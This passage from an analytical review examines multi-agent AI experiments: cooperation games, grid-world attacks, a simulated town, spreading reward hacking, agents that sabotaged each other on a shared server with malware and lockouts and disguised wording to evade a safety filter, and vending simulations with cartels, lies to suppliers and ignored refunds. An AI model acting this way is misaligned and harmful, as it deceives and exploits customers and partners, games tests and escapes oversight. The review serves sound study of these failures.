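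The models cut their contributions when others were generous as well as when others were selfish, so the cuts were not retaliation for free riding. When all five partners gave the maximum, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 4.5 units, less than it gave beside free riders, and Claude and Gemini also gave less than an equal share. Players also could not fine a specific player or leave the game.

One sentence in the prompt could change contributions more than the partners' behaviour did. With no risk of disaster, players only lose by contributing, yet under a neutrally worded prompt Claude still gave about 18 units and Gemini 20. When the researchers added that only the player's own cash mattered, these amounts fell to 0.3 and 1.4. Each condition had only ten games, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large change. Part of the models' apparent cooperativeness therefore comes from guessing what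 the user wants.

### When users copy success

Even if individual models adapt poorly, a population of them can change as users switch to whatever works. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote strategies for 20-round games and then turned them into programs. Half the instructions asked for a selfish strategy and half for a collective one, using several synonyms for each. In the public goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5's programs cooperated 68% of the time under collective instructions and 8% under selfish ones. The figures were 67% and 9% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and 39% and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

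The programs were fixed but could respond to earlier rounds. Gemini's collective programs behaved most like a rule that cooperates only if all three other players cooperated in the previous round, so a single defector could stop them from cooperating. Claude's and GPT's were closer to a rule that needs only one other cooperator, so they could keep cooperating when two of the three other players defected.

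The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of others who earned more. The table shows the state of the population after about 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare ranges from 0 (the worst possible total for the group) to 100 (the best).

| Game | Groups of 4: users with collective instructions | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: users with collective instructions | Groups of 64: welfare |
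|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65 | 11% | 4 |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57 | 9% | 23 |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91 | 19% | 15 |

In the public goods game, a player got back 0.5 units for each unit it contributed in a group of four, but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consisted entirely of cooperators, who did well enough that others copied them. This rarely happened in large groups, where the population became hostile because users chose more selfish instructions, even though no model's disposition changed.

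Players in these games saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not single out a defector. Vallinder and Hughes had earlier run an experiment in which agents could single out defectors. The agents played a donor game, in which helping another player reduces one's own payoff, and passed their strategies on to later generations. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that punishment helped one model's population sustain cooperation, even though punishing others reduced the punisher's own payoff. Whether agents can use punishment well therefore seems to depend on the model.

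### Attacks under scarcity

In these games, the worst a player could do was withhold something or impose a fine. Agents in simulated societies can have more drastic options. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested agents on a grid, where they used energy with every step and died when it ran out. They could gather energy, share it, or kill another agent and take what it had. In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food on the grid.

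GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and the two Gemini 2.5 models each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as a survival instinct, and the drop under the game prompt as a sign that GPT-4o had taken the danger seriously. The drop shows at least as clearly how much the model's behavior depends on one sentence of the prompt. It may also be partly due to chance. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each condition had six trials and that GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one. If the prompt had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur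 about 8% of the time.

The attacks are also poor evidence that the agents were responding to hostility. In one trial that the researchers quote, the agent's reasoning did mention an earlier attack by its partner. In another, the partner had merely failed to answer a message, and the agent decided that taking the partner's energy might be the only way to survive. This was robbery motivated by scarcity, rather than retaliation or pre-emption. The prompt had also listed killing for energy among the few things an agent could do.

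*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) combined scarcity with threats. Twenty copies of GPT-5 mini built industry and armies while using up a shared biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out. An attacker needed more military units than its target. Both sides lost as many units as the target had, and the attacker could then seize up to one unit of industry for each military unit it had left. An attacker with eight units against five would keep three and could take up to three units of industry. All agents started with equal armies, so attacking made sense only once a neighbour had fallen behind.

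When agents could see their neighbours' holdings, attacks almost tripled, most likely because agents could now pick out weak targets, though runs also lasted longer, which left more time for fighting. But the share of the biosphere that survived also rose, from 3.5% to 22.6%, and roughly twice as many runs ended with several agents surviving. These results come from 96 exploratory runs, with only one run for each combination of settings.

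The researchers then let agents announce whom they would attack next. Runs that ended in collapse fell from 40% to 7%, but the average share of agents that survived also fell, from 65% to 35%, and attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per run. The threats therefore did not deter attacks. Agents made false announcements even when nobody had told them they could lie. Explicit permission to lie mainly led to more bluffs and diversions, rather than more attacks on neighbours they had promised to leave alone. When agents could also see how truthful their neighbours had been, no run ended in collapse, but agents fought about as much as before.

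Totals like these cannot distinguish retaliation from attacks on weak neighbours. All the agents also ran on the same model and had false information about how the biosphere worked, so the results may not carry over to other models or to agents with accurate information.

### Emergence World

The best-known claim that hostile neighbours corrupt a peaceful model comes from the company Emergence AI. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town in which ten agents lived for 15 days. The agents had more than 120 tools for actions such as moving, talking, voting and working. They could also punch, steal and commit arson, though the rules forbade all three. Four versions of the town each ran on a different model, and a fifth mixed all four.

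| Town | Agents alive at the end | Violence | Violations per 100 actions by the same model in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Extreme | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Extreme | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low | 0.5 |
| Mixed | 3 | Medium | – |

Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves but committed some in a town they shared with other models' agents. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift" and argue that an agent's conduct depends partly on the population around it. The violation counts give little evidence that Claude agents became coercive. The two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three violations in 8,168 actions. The same agent committed all three, and two were thefts. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the town's 237 violations.

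By another measure, the Claude agents behaved better among hostile agents than among themselves. The researchers checked the agents' statements against the town's accounts and found 18 cases in the Claude town of agents pleading poverty to get credits while they still had some, more than in any other town. At that rate, the two Claude agents in the mixed town would have produced three or four cases, but none of the 12 confirmed deceptions there came from them.

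The largest change was also towards peace. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other and in 0.4% in the mixed town. The mixed town had only three Grok agents, and one of them committed nine of their ten violations, so this is only weak evidence that calmer neighbours restrained them.

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say that the broad outcome was consistent, but their figures come from one representative run per town. They make no statistical claim about the models, which were cheaper versions rather than the companies' best. Work by Hyland-Wood and colleagues shows that a single run can mislead. They rebuilt the town from the published prompts and logs and filled it with Grok agents. With no enforcement, three runs under the same rules produced 33, 4 and 0 crimes. In a later condition, five runs ranged from 2 crimes to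 123.

Most of the violence in the rebuilt town came from an agent playing its assigned role. One character, Anchor, committed 827 of the 917 crimes in the second set of experiments, and its profile called for it to "manufacture productive conflict" through "physical confrontations". The profile does not explain everything, though, because in the original mixed town, a Gemini agent with the Anchor profile committed only three violations, while two Gemini agents with other profiles committed most of the rest.

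When victims and witnesses could report crimes and have the offender sanctioned, Anchor kept committing them. In its written reasoning, it treated a report as more conflict rather than as a penalty. Crimes by the other nine agents fell from 39 to 18 in one version and 9 in another, over five runs each, which may be a deterrent effect. Offenders also committed 61 crimes against agents that had reported them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe this as retribution, but Anchor attacked all kinds of agents, and 25 of the 61 crimes happened in a single run. It's impossible to tell whether reporting made an agent a target without knowing the rate of attack on agents that had reported nobody.

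The rebuilt town doesn't independently confirm the original town's results either, because its designers adjusted it until the Grok agents became violent, and in the second set of experiments they made crime advantageous.

### Cheating without an attack

Peers can also change how a model behaves without harming it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents were told not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report any problem they could not solve as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier work. Of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

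Vaid then changed one feature of the record at a time. Most of these tests used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

- **An audit.** When a line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%.
- **A reviewer.** An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.
- **A warning.** After an honest teammate warned about the faulty test, 20% cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, and 82% if the record marked it as accepted.

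Agents seem to have taken from the record both a method that worked and a sign that it was allowed. The audit line is a small test of deterrence. Agents could see from it that a cheat had been penalised, and about two thirds still copied the cheat.

Some of the initial cheating came from the prompt. The team instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents that worked alone with this sentence in their prompt cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. So the wording alone can produce cheating, but it doesn't account for the effect of peers. With the rest of the set-up unchanged, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% with no accepted cheats in the record to 86% with one and 94% with three.

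The cheating also spread along chains of agents, and one planted cheater per network was enough to start it. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These results come from 20,111 agents, with hypotheses fixed in advance, so small samples cannot explain them, though they might explain the results from the grid world or the simulated towns. The range of situations was narrow, however. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. This resistance may not hold for all Claude models or all settings, since Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often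 than GPT-5.5 did.

The change in behaviour lasted about as long as the text that caused it stayed in the conversation. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% for agents whose predecessor had seen no cheat.

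## Agents that took conflicting instructions for attack

The players in the games described so far knew about each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company, which makes the Claude models, set three agents to work on one server without telling any of them about the others. The agents mistook one another's work for sabotage and began to sabotage each other.

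The server held an application's backend, the part that users don't see, written in Python. In each episode, three copies of the same model each received an order to rewrite it in a different language. TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* lists the languages as Go, Rust and TypeScript. Each order was for ordinary programming work, but at most one agent could carry out its order in full. Each copy worked from its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the researchers observed all three for four hours. They ran 120 episodes per model.

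### From interference to sabotage

An agent first noticed the others when something interfered with its work. The cause could have been a server fault, a colleague with a different assignment or an intruder, but every model Anthropic tested soon assumed the interference was deliberate. The agents protected their own versions of the backend and attacked their rivals' versions, and the attacks grew more aggressive as the episode went on. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and shut down rival programs, and released malware that copied itself. Some disguised this malware as another agent's, so a victim could easily have blamed the wrong rival.

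These attacks mix retaliation with pre-emption. An agent that shuts down a rival's program after losing its own is retaliating, but disabling the rival's account also stops the rival from acting again. The first agent to lock the others out was safe from a reply, as was the first student to press the button in Mifune and colleagues' experiment. Agents therefore gained by striking early and risked losing their access if they held back. By contrast, when one mistake starts a feud between tit-for-tat players, the harm stays at the same level.

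Similar fights had already broken out by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that a faulty set-up sometimes started several agents in the same folder, where they shared files and a limit on their requests. The agents were solving maths problems, so their instructions did not conflict, but many still shut down the agents they shared resources with. They also launched decoys or renamed their own programs to avoid being shut down themselves.

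In that case, some agents decided that a safety filter was stopping programs whose reasoning contained certain keywords, and began to disguise their wording. Other agents were actually attacking them, so this was the opposite of the error on the server. Together, the two cases suggest that the agents were bad at guessing hidden causes, rather than just quick to suspect an attack.

### How the fighting ended

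Anthropic sorted the episodes by their endings:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up and refused to escalate, which is a form of withdrawal.
- **Truce:** all three agreed to a resolution, by standing down or through some other arrangement.
- **Not settled:** the agents reached none of these endings within the four hours.

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes, or about 118 of 120. Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never resolved, with dozens in the second group. Most episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours. The gap between Mythos 5 and the older models is too wide to be due to chance in samples of this size.

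But the truces often came late. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and then reversed the lockout, after which all three made peace. Anthropic counts these episodes as truces, so the 98% does not measure how much damage the agents did before making peace. More capable agents could also use force sooner. Anthropic concludes that the ability to get along with others does not simply grow with a model's other abilities.

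Agents usually began to make peace when they recognised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They had no official way to talk, so they left messages in text files and in the notes attached to code changes. They apologised, removed their malicious programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers "have behaved with integrity" and that it had itself behaved badly. Removing the programs probably mattered more than apologising, because the other agents could check the removal and because it left the apologising agent with fewer ways to attack. In an experiment by Ufeoshi and colleagues, Mistral Large 3 apologised and then kept defecting.

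Anthropic attributes the poor record of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to a recurring inability to consider the goals of others. The same two models coordinated badly when their agents shared a goal. In groups of 80 agents building a computer game, they proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes clashed. Their behaviour on the server may therefore come less from aggression than from a failure to consider other agents at all. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes to the game, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. On the server, the agents could not avoid each other because all three needed the same backend.

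### A contest without the users

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest in which they compared how well the application performed in each language, and the losers handed the backend over to the winner. In the case Anthropic describes in most detail, the Rust agent expected Rust to win and looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour it. In its reasoning, it warned itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up their claim to the backend.

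A contest is a sensible way to stop a fight, because the contestants accept the result in advance. But the losing agents gave up their users' instructions under a deal the users had no part in. A user might have wanted TypeScript because the company's programmers already knew it, which a performance test does not measure. The choice of measures also favored the agent that was better at negotiating. Anthropic's definition of a truce covers such deals, so the 98% may overstate how often the agents ended a conflict in a way their users would have accepted.

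Giving way to other agents is also dangerous when those agents are pursuing a harmful goal. Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that large-scale collusion becomes more likely if agents readily drop their own tasks for one that a group assigns. Yet agents that hold on to their tasks too firmly end up in fights like those on the server. Anderson expects developers to find it difficult to balance these two risks.

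Agents that asked a human to decide avoided both problems. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher whom TechRadar consulted, warned that two agents could cause an incident because neither understands "the intent or authority of the other". Authority is harder to determine here, because an agent may work out what its rival is trying to do and still not know whose instructions should take precedence.

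### Misreading intent

*Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) uses the term *attributional inference* for working out the intentions behind observed behaviour. It treats this as reasoning about text, because agents usually interact through language. The agents on the server, however, at first had only the effects of one another's work as evidence. People misjudge such evidence too. Psychologists call the tendency to see hostility in ambiguous acts *hostile attribution bias*, and *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (2025) cites several studies of its relation to aggression.

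The interference was ambiguous because a saboteur and a colleague with a different assignment would both overwrite an agent's work. Suppose an agent puts the chance of sabotage at 20%. If both explanations predict the overwriting equally well, seeing it should leave the estimate at 20%. Now the agent strikes back, and its rival responds with a disguised program. Suppose a saboteur would do this 90% of the time, and a colleague who had just come under attack would do it 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of sabotage is now

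(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 22%

An agent that ignores its own attack is more likely to take the response as a sign of hostility. To use invented numbers, if it thinks only 5% of colleagues would release a disguised program unprovoked, its estimate that the colleague is hostile jumps to 82%. Further exchanges make it more certain, even though its own attacks are provoking the responses. This mechanism would explain why the agents kept escalating. It would also explain why admitting fault helped, since an agent that remembers its own attack has an innocent explanation for the response.

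The agents were wrong only about their rivals' intent, since their assignments really did conflict. Even an agent that understood its rivals perfectly could not have finished its job while they were finishing theirs. But it would have known that they were colleagues rather than intruders, so its best response would have been to stop and find out who should go ahead instead of defending the server.

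Language models do not seem generally inclined to suspect malice. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent could have identified the liar from contradictions between the reports. The Sonnet models were too trusting, and their accuracy fell to 62% at higher rates of lying, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

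*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) found a similar leniency towards people. The study used a story about an employee who learns of colleagues' misconduct and either reports it or keeps quiet. People asked to explain the employee's choice mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 9% to 16% of their answers, depending on the version of the story. The language model Gemma 4 12B did so in at most 1%. When the story included a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. Gemma was judging as a bystander, while the agents on the server had their own tasks to finish. Being blocked may have given those agents a reason to assume malice, much as the grudge did for Gemma.

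Alternatively, the agents' drive to finish the task may have come first, and the belief in sabotage may have served to justify it. Anderson attributes the conflict to overeagerness. In a review of separate cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Agents on the server may likewise have favoured the interpretation that let them carry on.

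Some of the agents' reasoning supports this account. One Mythos Preview agent had thought of the innocent explanation, noting that locking out the others could harm "real colleagues". It kept considering the lockout because it feared an endless struggle that would make the server unusable.

Researchers could test the two accounts by telling the agents from the start that they share the server with colleagues who have other orders. If mistaken beliefs cause the sabotage, most of it should disappear, but if the drive to finish the task causes it, much of it should remain. Anthropic does not report such a test. The truces fit the mistaken-belief account better, since agents that recognised the others' motives tended to stop fighting. But an agent might also decide to stop first and then look for a kinder explanation of the others' behaviour.

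### Copies without a channel

The models also differ in age, ability and training, any of which could explain part of the result, so Mythos 5's truces are not evidence for any particular training method. Anderson worries that more aggressive reinforcement learning will make agents overeager, so that subtler mistakes by the people deploying them lead to conflict. Mythos 5 counts against the simplest version of this worry, because it is one of the newest models and made peace most reliably, although its agents also started fights.

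The wording of the instructions may have mattered as much as the model. In Masumori and Ikegami's grid world, for example, GPT-4o attacked less often when its prompt mentioned a game. Adding a sentence about the server's other users, or about when to stop and ask, might have prevented many of the conflicts.

A channel for talking might have prevented other fights. Without one, agents can do great damage even if they suspect nobody. When Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, they flooded the system with automatic requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. On the server, agents had to invent a way to communicate in the middle of a fight, and a model could have failed at that even if it understood the others' motives.

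All three agents in an episode were also copies of one model, and copies tend to act alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. If one copy on the server was inclined towards sabotage, the others probably were too, and a copy that was ready to apologise was likely to find the others ready to accept. Anthropic did not mix models in this experiment, so the 98% applies only to Mythos 5 agents facing their own copies. If a Mythos 5 agent locked out two Sonnet 4.6 agents and then restored their access to make peace, the Sonnet agents might use that access to lock it out.

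## Training models to withstand exploiters, and what it cost

The agents on Anthropic's server mistook colleagues for enemies, but an agent that runs a business can instead trust a supplier that means to cheat it. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly to resist such opponents, found that this training had contributed to dishonesty, and left it out of the next model, Opus 4.8. When both models ran the same simulated business, Vending-Bench 2, Opus 4.8 was more honest but lost far more money to cheats.

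### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models behave over long tasks, built the simulation. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It looks for suppliers, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Its score is its final account balance, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists the second version's additions, including adversarial suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds.

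A year of business produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the record has to be shortened from time to time. This step, called *compaction*, may remove details that the agent needs later.

In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location, and customers almost always choose the cheapest product. The agents can email one another, trade, and report a rival for unfair behaviour. According to the reference page *Andon Labs*, the prompt in the Mythos Preview tests threatened to shut down agents that performed poorly.

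These rules favour aggression because an agent ranked against its rivals can gain by making them poorer, and the threat of shutdown makes losing worse. In Maynard Smith and Price's simulated animal contests, hawks also did best when retreating scored as low as a serious injury.

### Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8

Anthropic reports the final balances at two levels of *effort*, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

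| Effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 | $7,945 |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | $2,184 |

Neither model performed at an expert level, since Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. The drop from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 was unusual, because Opus 4.8 did better on nearly all of Anthropic's other tests of ability. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 made less money because it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals with other agents.

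Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did. In one run, a supplier talked it into paying more than $9,000 for a "membership", which is more than its average final balance at either effort level. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. In the Arena, Opus 4.8 finished behind both Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

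Opus 4.8 had other problems that no opponent caused. It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced a Coke well above its competitors and kept the price there after sales stopped, citing "premium positioning". It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. Training in business skills might have fixed these problems, but better resistance to cheats would not have.

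Memory may also explain part of the gap. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning text as it did at high effort, or as Opus 4.7 did at maximum. This more than doubled the number of compactions. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 did better at high effort because it remembered things for longer. If so, the $7,945 difference overstates what the missing training was worth. At high effort, the difference was about a quarter of that. But even with each model at its better setting, Opus 4.8 made only a little more than half as much as Opus 4.7.

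Opus 4.8 was also somewhat less resistant to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, though Anthropic's safeguards closed this gap in practice. The weakness against adversaries therefore extended beyond one game, but Anthropic does not attribute the lower resistance to prompt injection to the missing training.

In return, Opus 4.8 behaved more honestly. According to Andon Labs, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds, and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 did only the price-fixing, and less often.

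### Fable 5 and Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 twelve days after Opus 4.8, and some of the old conduct came back. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Fable 5 planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In another case, it falsely told a supplier that a rival distributor had quoted a lower price.

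Andon Labs also ran the Arena five times with Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 competing, and every proposal to fix prices came from Fable 5. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With samples this small, a gap at least this wide would appear about 10% of the time even if the two models were equally prone to form cartels.

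Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, so it had more chances to collude. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because Fable 5's rate of coordination emails was still more than double Opus 4.8's after Andon Labs adjusted for the total number of emails.

Despite its misconduct, Fable 5 finished last of the three in the Arena. In the single-player game, it earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of effort, including high effort, where Anthropic reports its best result.

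Opus 5 followed in July 2026 and was both dishonest and commercially successful. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports an average final balance of $11,182, a record slightly above Opus 4.7's balance. The article links this figure to the competitive game, but it is more likely a single-player score, since another model won the Arena.

The winner, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, paid customers $655 in refunds, while Opus 5 paid $8.54 across six Arena runs. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money and computing by ignoring refund emails, because there was no clear penalty for doing so. It also invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. Across all its runs, Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements and broke 11 truces, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, a Chinese model.

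### Defence, retaliation and exploitation

Much of this conduct had nothing to do with resisting attack. The table sorts it by what the other party had done first.

| Conduct | Who loses by it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a fraudulent or overpriced offer | The would-be cheat | Defence, by withdrawal |
| Threatening a price war when a rival undercuts an agreed price | The rival, and customers if it works | Threat of retaliation |
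| Breaking a truce | The rival | Retaliation if the rival cheated first, otherwise exploitation |
| Inventing a competitor's quote | The supplier | Mostly exploitation |
| Ignoring refund requests | Customers | Exploitation |
| Starting or joining a cartel | Customers | Exploitation |
| Making a rival dependent in order to control its prices | The rival | Exploitation |

Opus 4.7's most useful skill, turning down fraudulent wholesalers, was in the first row. A buyer that does this loses nothing and harms no honest party. Hard bargaining is also defensive when the supplier is overcharging, and an agent can do it without lying by refusing to buy or by asking other suppliers for real quotes.

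Opus 4.8 gave the clearest example of retaliation, even though it was the better-behaved model. It frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they broke a price agreement. In one email it told a group of sellers that a competitor, Eastport, "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom", and asked for a return to the agreed prices. Here the model openly made the threat that researchers had tried to infer from the behaviour of pricing algorithms. Eastport had provoked the threat by cutting its price, but the threat protected a cartel. In another run, Opus 4.8 raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34% under such an agreement.

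Broken truces are harder to classify, because the count of 11 for Opus 5 does not show how often the rival had cheated first. Customers gain when somebody breaks an agreement to keep prices high, so a model that kept every such promise would not necessarily be safer for the public.

The withheld refunds have no comparable excuse. Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring the emails would cost it nothing, which is a motive for ignoring genuine claims as well. An agent could reasonably check refund requests in a simulation with dishonest parties, since some might be false. In its written reasoning for the plan to make a rival dependent, Fable 5 described "an opportunity to profit" and not a danger, though the plan might look like pre-emption because the prompt set the agents against each other.

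So the models were mostly not overdoing self-defence. They were taking money from customers, suppliers and rivals that had not attacked them.

### How much the training explains

Anthropic says that the training for Opus 4.7 "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". This claim deserves some weight because the company could examine its own training and removed something commercially useful as a result. But Anthropic does not report how large the contribution was in its account of the Vending-Bench results, and comparing the two finished models cannot show this.

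Training among cheats could teach a model to exploit others more readily than it teaches it to retaliate. If a training environment rewards profit and does not penalise lying, a model that lies to get a better deal benefits within the same run and learns to lie again. Claude World, a fan site, recounts that Opus 4.6 told one supplier it was a loyal customer that bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. The supplier cut its price by 40%, but Opus 4.6 had bought from competitors and placed only one more order with that supplier. Retaliation usually brings a benefit only later, so simple learners tend to give up on it.

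However, Anthropic trained business skills and robustness against adversarial agents at the same time, and either could have produced the dishonesty. Researchers could separate the effects by training four versions of a model, with neither kind of training, business training only, robustness training only, and both. If the model with only robustness training resisted scams and told the truth, Anthropic could have kept that training and dropped the business training. If that model also lied, learning to expect deception might itself encourage a model to deceive.

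Other parts of the training probably also changed. Opus 4.8 was much more likely than earlier models to report flaws in code. It took fewer unauthorised shortcuts in tests with impossible computer tasks, and its visible reasoning misrepresented its behaviour less than half as often as Opus 4.7's did. Removing one kind of business training seems unlikely to have produced all these improvements, so Opus 4.8 might have been more honest with suppliers even if Anthropic had kept that training.

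The conduct also began before Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 had already lied to suppliers, avoided refunds and organised a cartel in the Arena. At the time, Futurism reported that it outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in the simulation. Opus 4.6 may have had similar training, or the dishonesty may have had another source that Opus 4.7 shared. The same uncertainty applies to Fable 5, whose training must have overlapped with that of Opus 4.8 but may or may not have included the environments that Anthropic removed.

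The instruction to do whatever it takes to maximise the agent's bank balance may also have contributed, since some models may have interpreted it as permission to misbehave. That could help explain why several models misbehaved, but not why they differed under similar instructions.

### Knowing that it is a game

A model that recognises it is in a simulation may conclude that its lies hurt nobody. Fable 5 reasoned this way about a payment it owed, noting that the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 often recognised the simulation too, but this could make its behaviour better or worse. Andon Labs found that it sometimes reasoned about what punishment the designers might have programmed. It declined one cartel because colluding was "risky and probably against the rules".

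This is deterrence by an expected penalty, and it may fail where the model expects none. Opus 4.8's better record is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than its actions alone suggest. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, had turned down collusion on the grounds that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

Opus 4.8 was also better than its predecessor at spotting artificial situations. When the UK AI Security Institute asked the models to distinguish real usage records from synthetic copies of the same tasks, Opus 4.8 was right 79% of the time and Opus 4.7 was right 68% of the time. The newer model may have behaved better partly because it more often suspected a test. Anthropic found that suppressing Opus 4.8's internal signals of this suspicion changed its behaviour only modestly, but those experiments did not involve running a vending business.

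Fable 5 refused some misconduct even in a game, but not consistently. Early in one run it rejected price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in that run it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the act, since quiet collusion is harder to spot than outright fraud. A few cases cannot establish this, but researchers could test it by keeping the harm of an act the same and varying only the chance that an auditor would find it.

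The removed training probably made dishonesty more common, but was not the only cause. The evidence that removing the training weakened Opus 4.8's defences is somewhat stronger, because Anthropic and Andon Labs both identified losses to scams, which the training was meant to prevent. The size of the effect remains uncertain because of the memory problem.

### Skill without dishonesty

When it released Opus 4.8, Anthropic said it was working on training to improve business ability while keeping the model's conduct ethical. Results from OpenAI's models suggest this is possible. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-5.5 had beaten Opus 4.7 with clean tactics. Altman had an interest in praising his company's model, but GPT-5.5 refused every invitation to collude in Andon Labs' later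 runs, which supports part of his claim. GPT-5.6 Sol then won the Arena while paying far more in refunds than Opus 5, though it also broke two truces.

Fable 5 lied and colluded but still lost to Opus 4.8, so dishonesty was neither necessary nor sufficient for success in the Arena. The refunds show that some dishonesty can be worth little. If the $655 that GPT-5.6 Sol paid covers the same six runs, that is about $109 a run.

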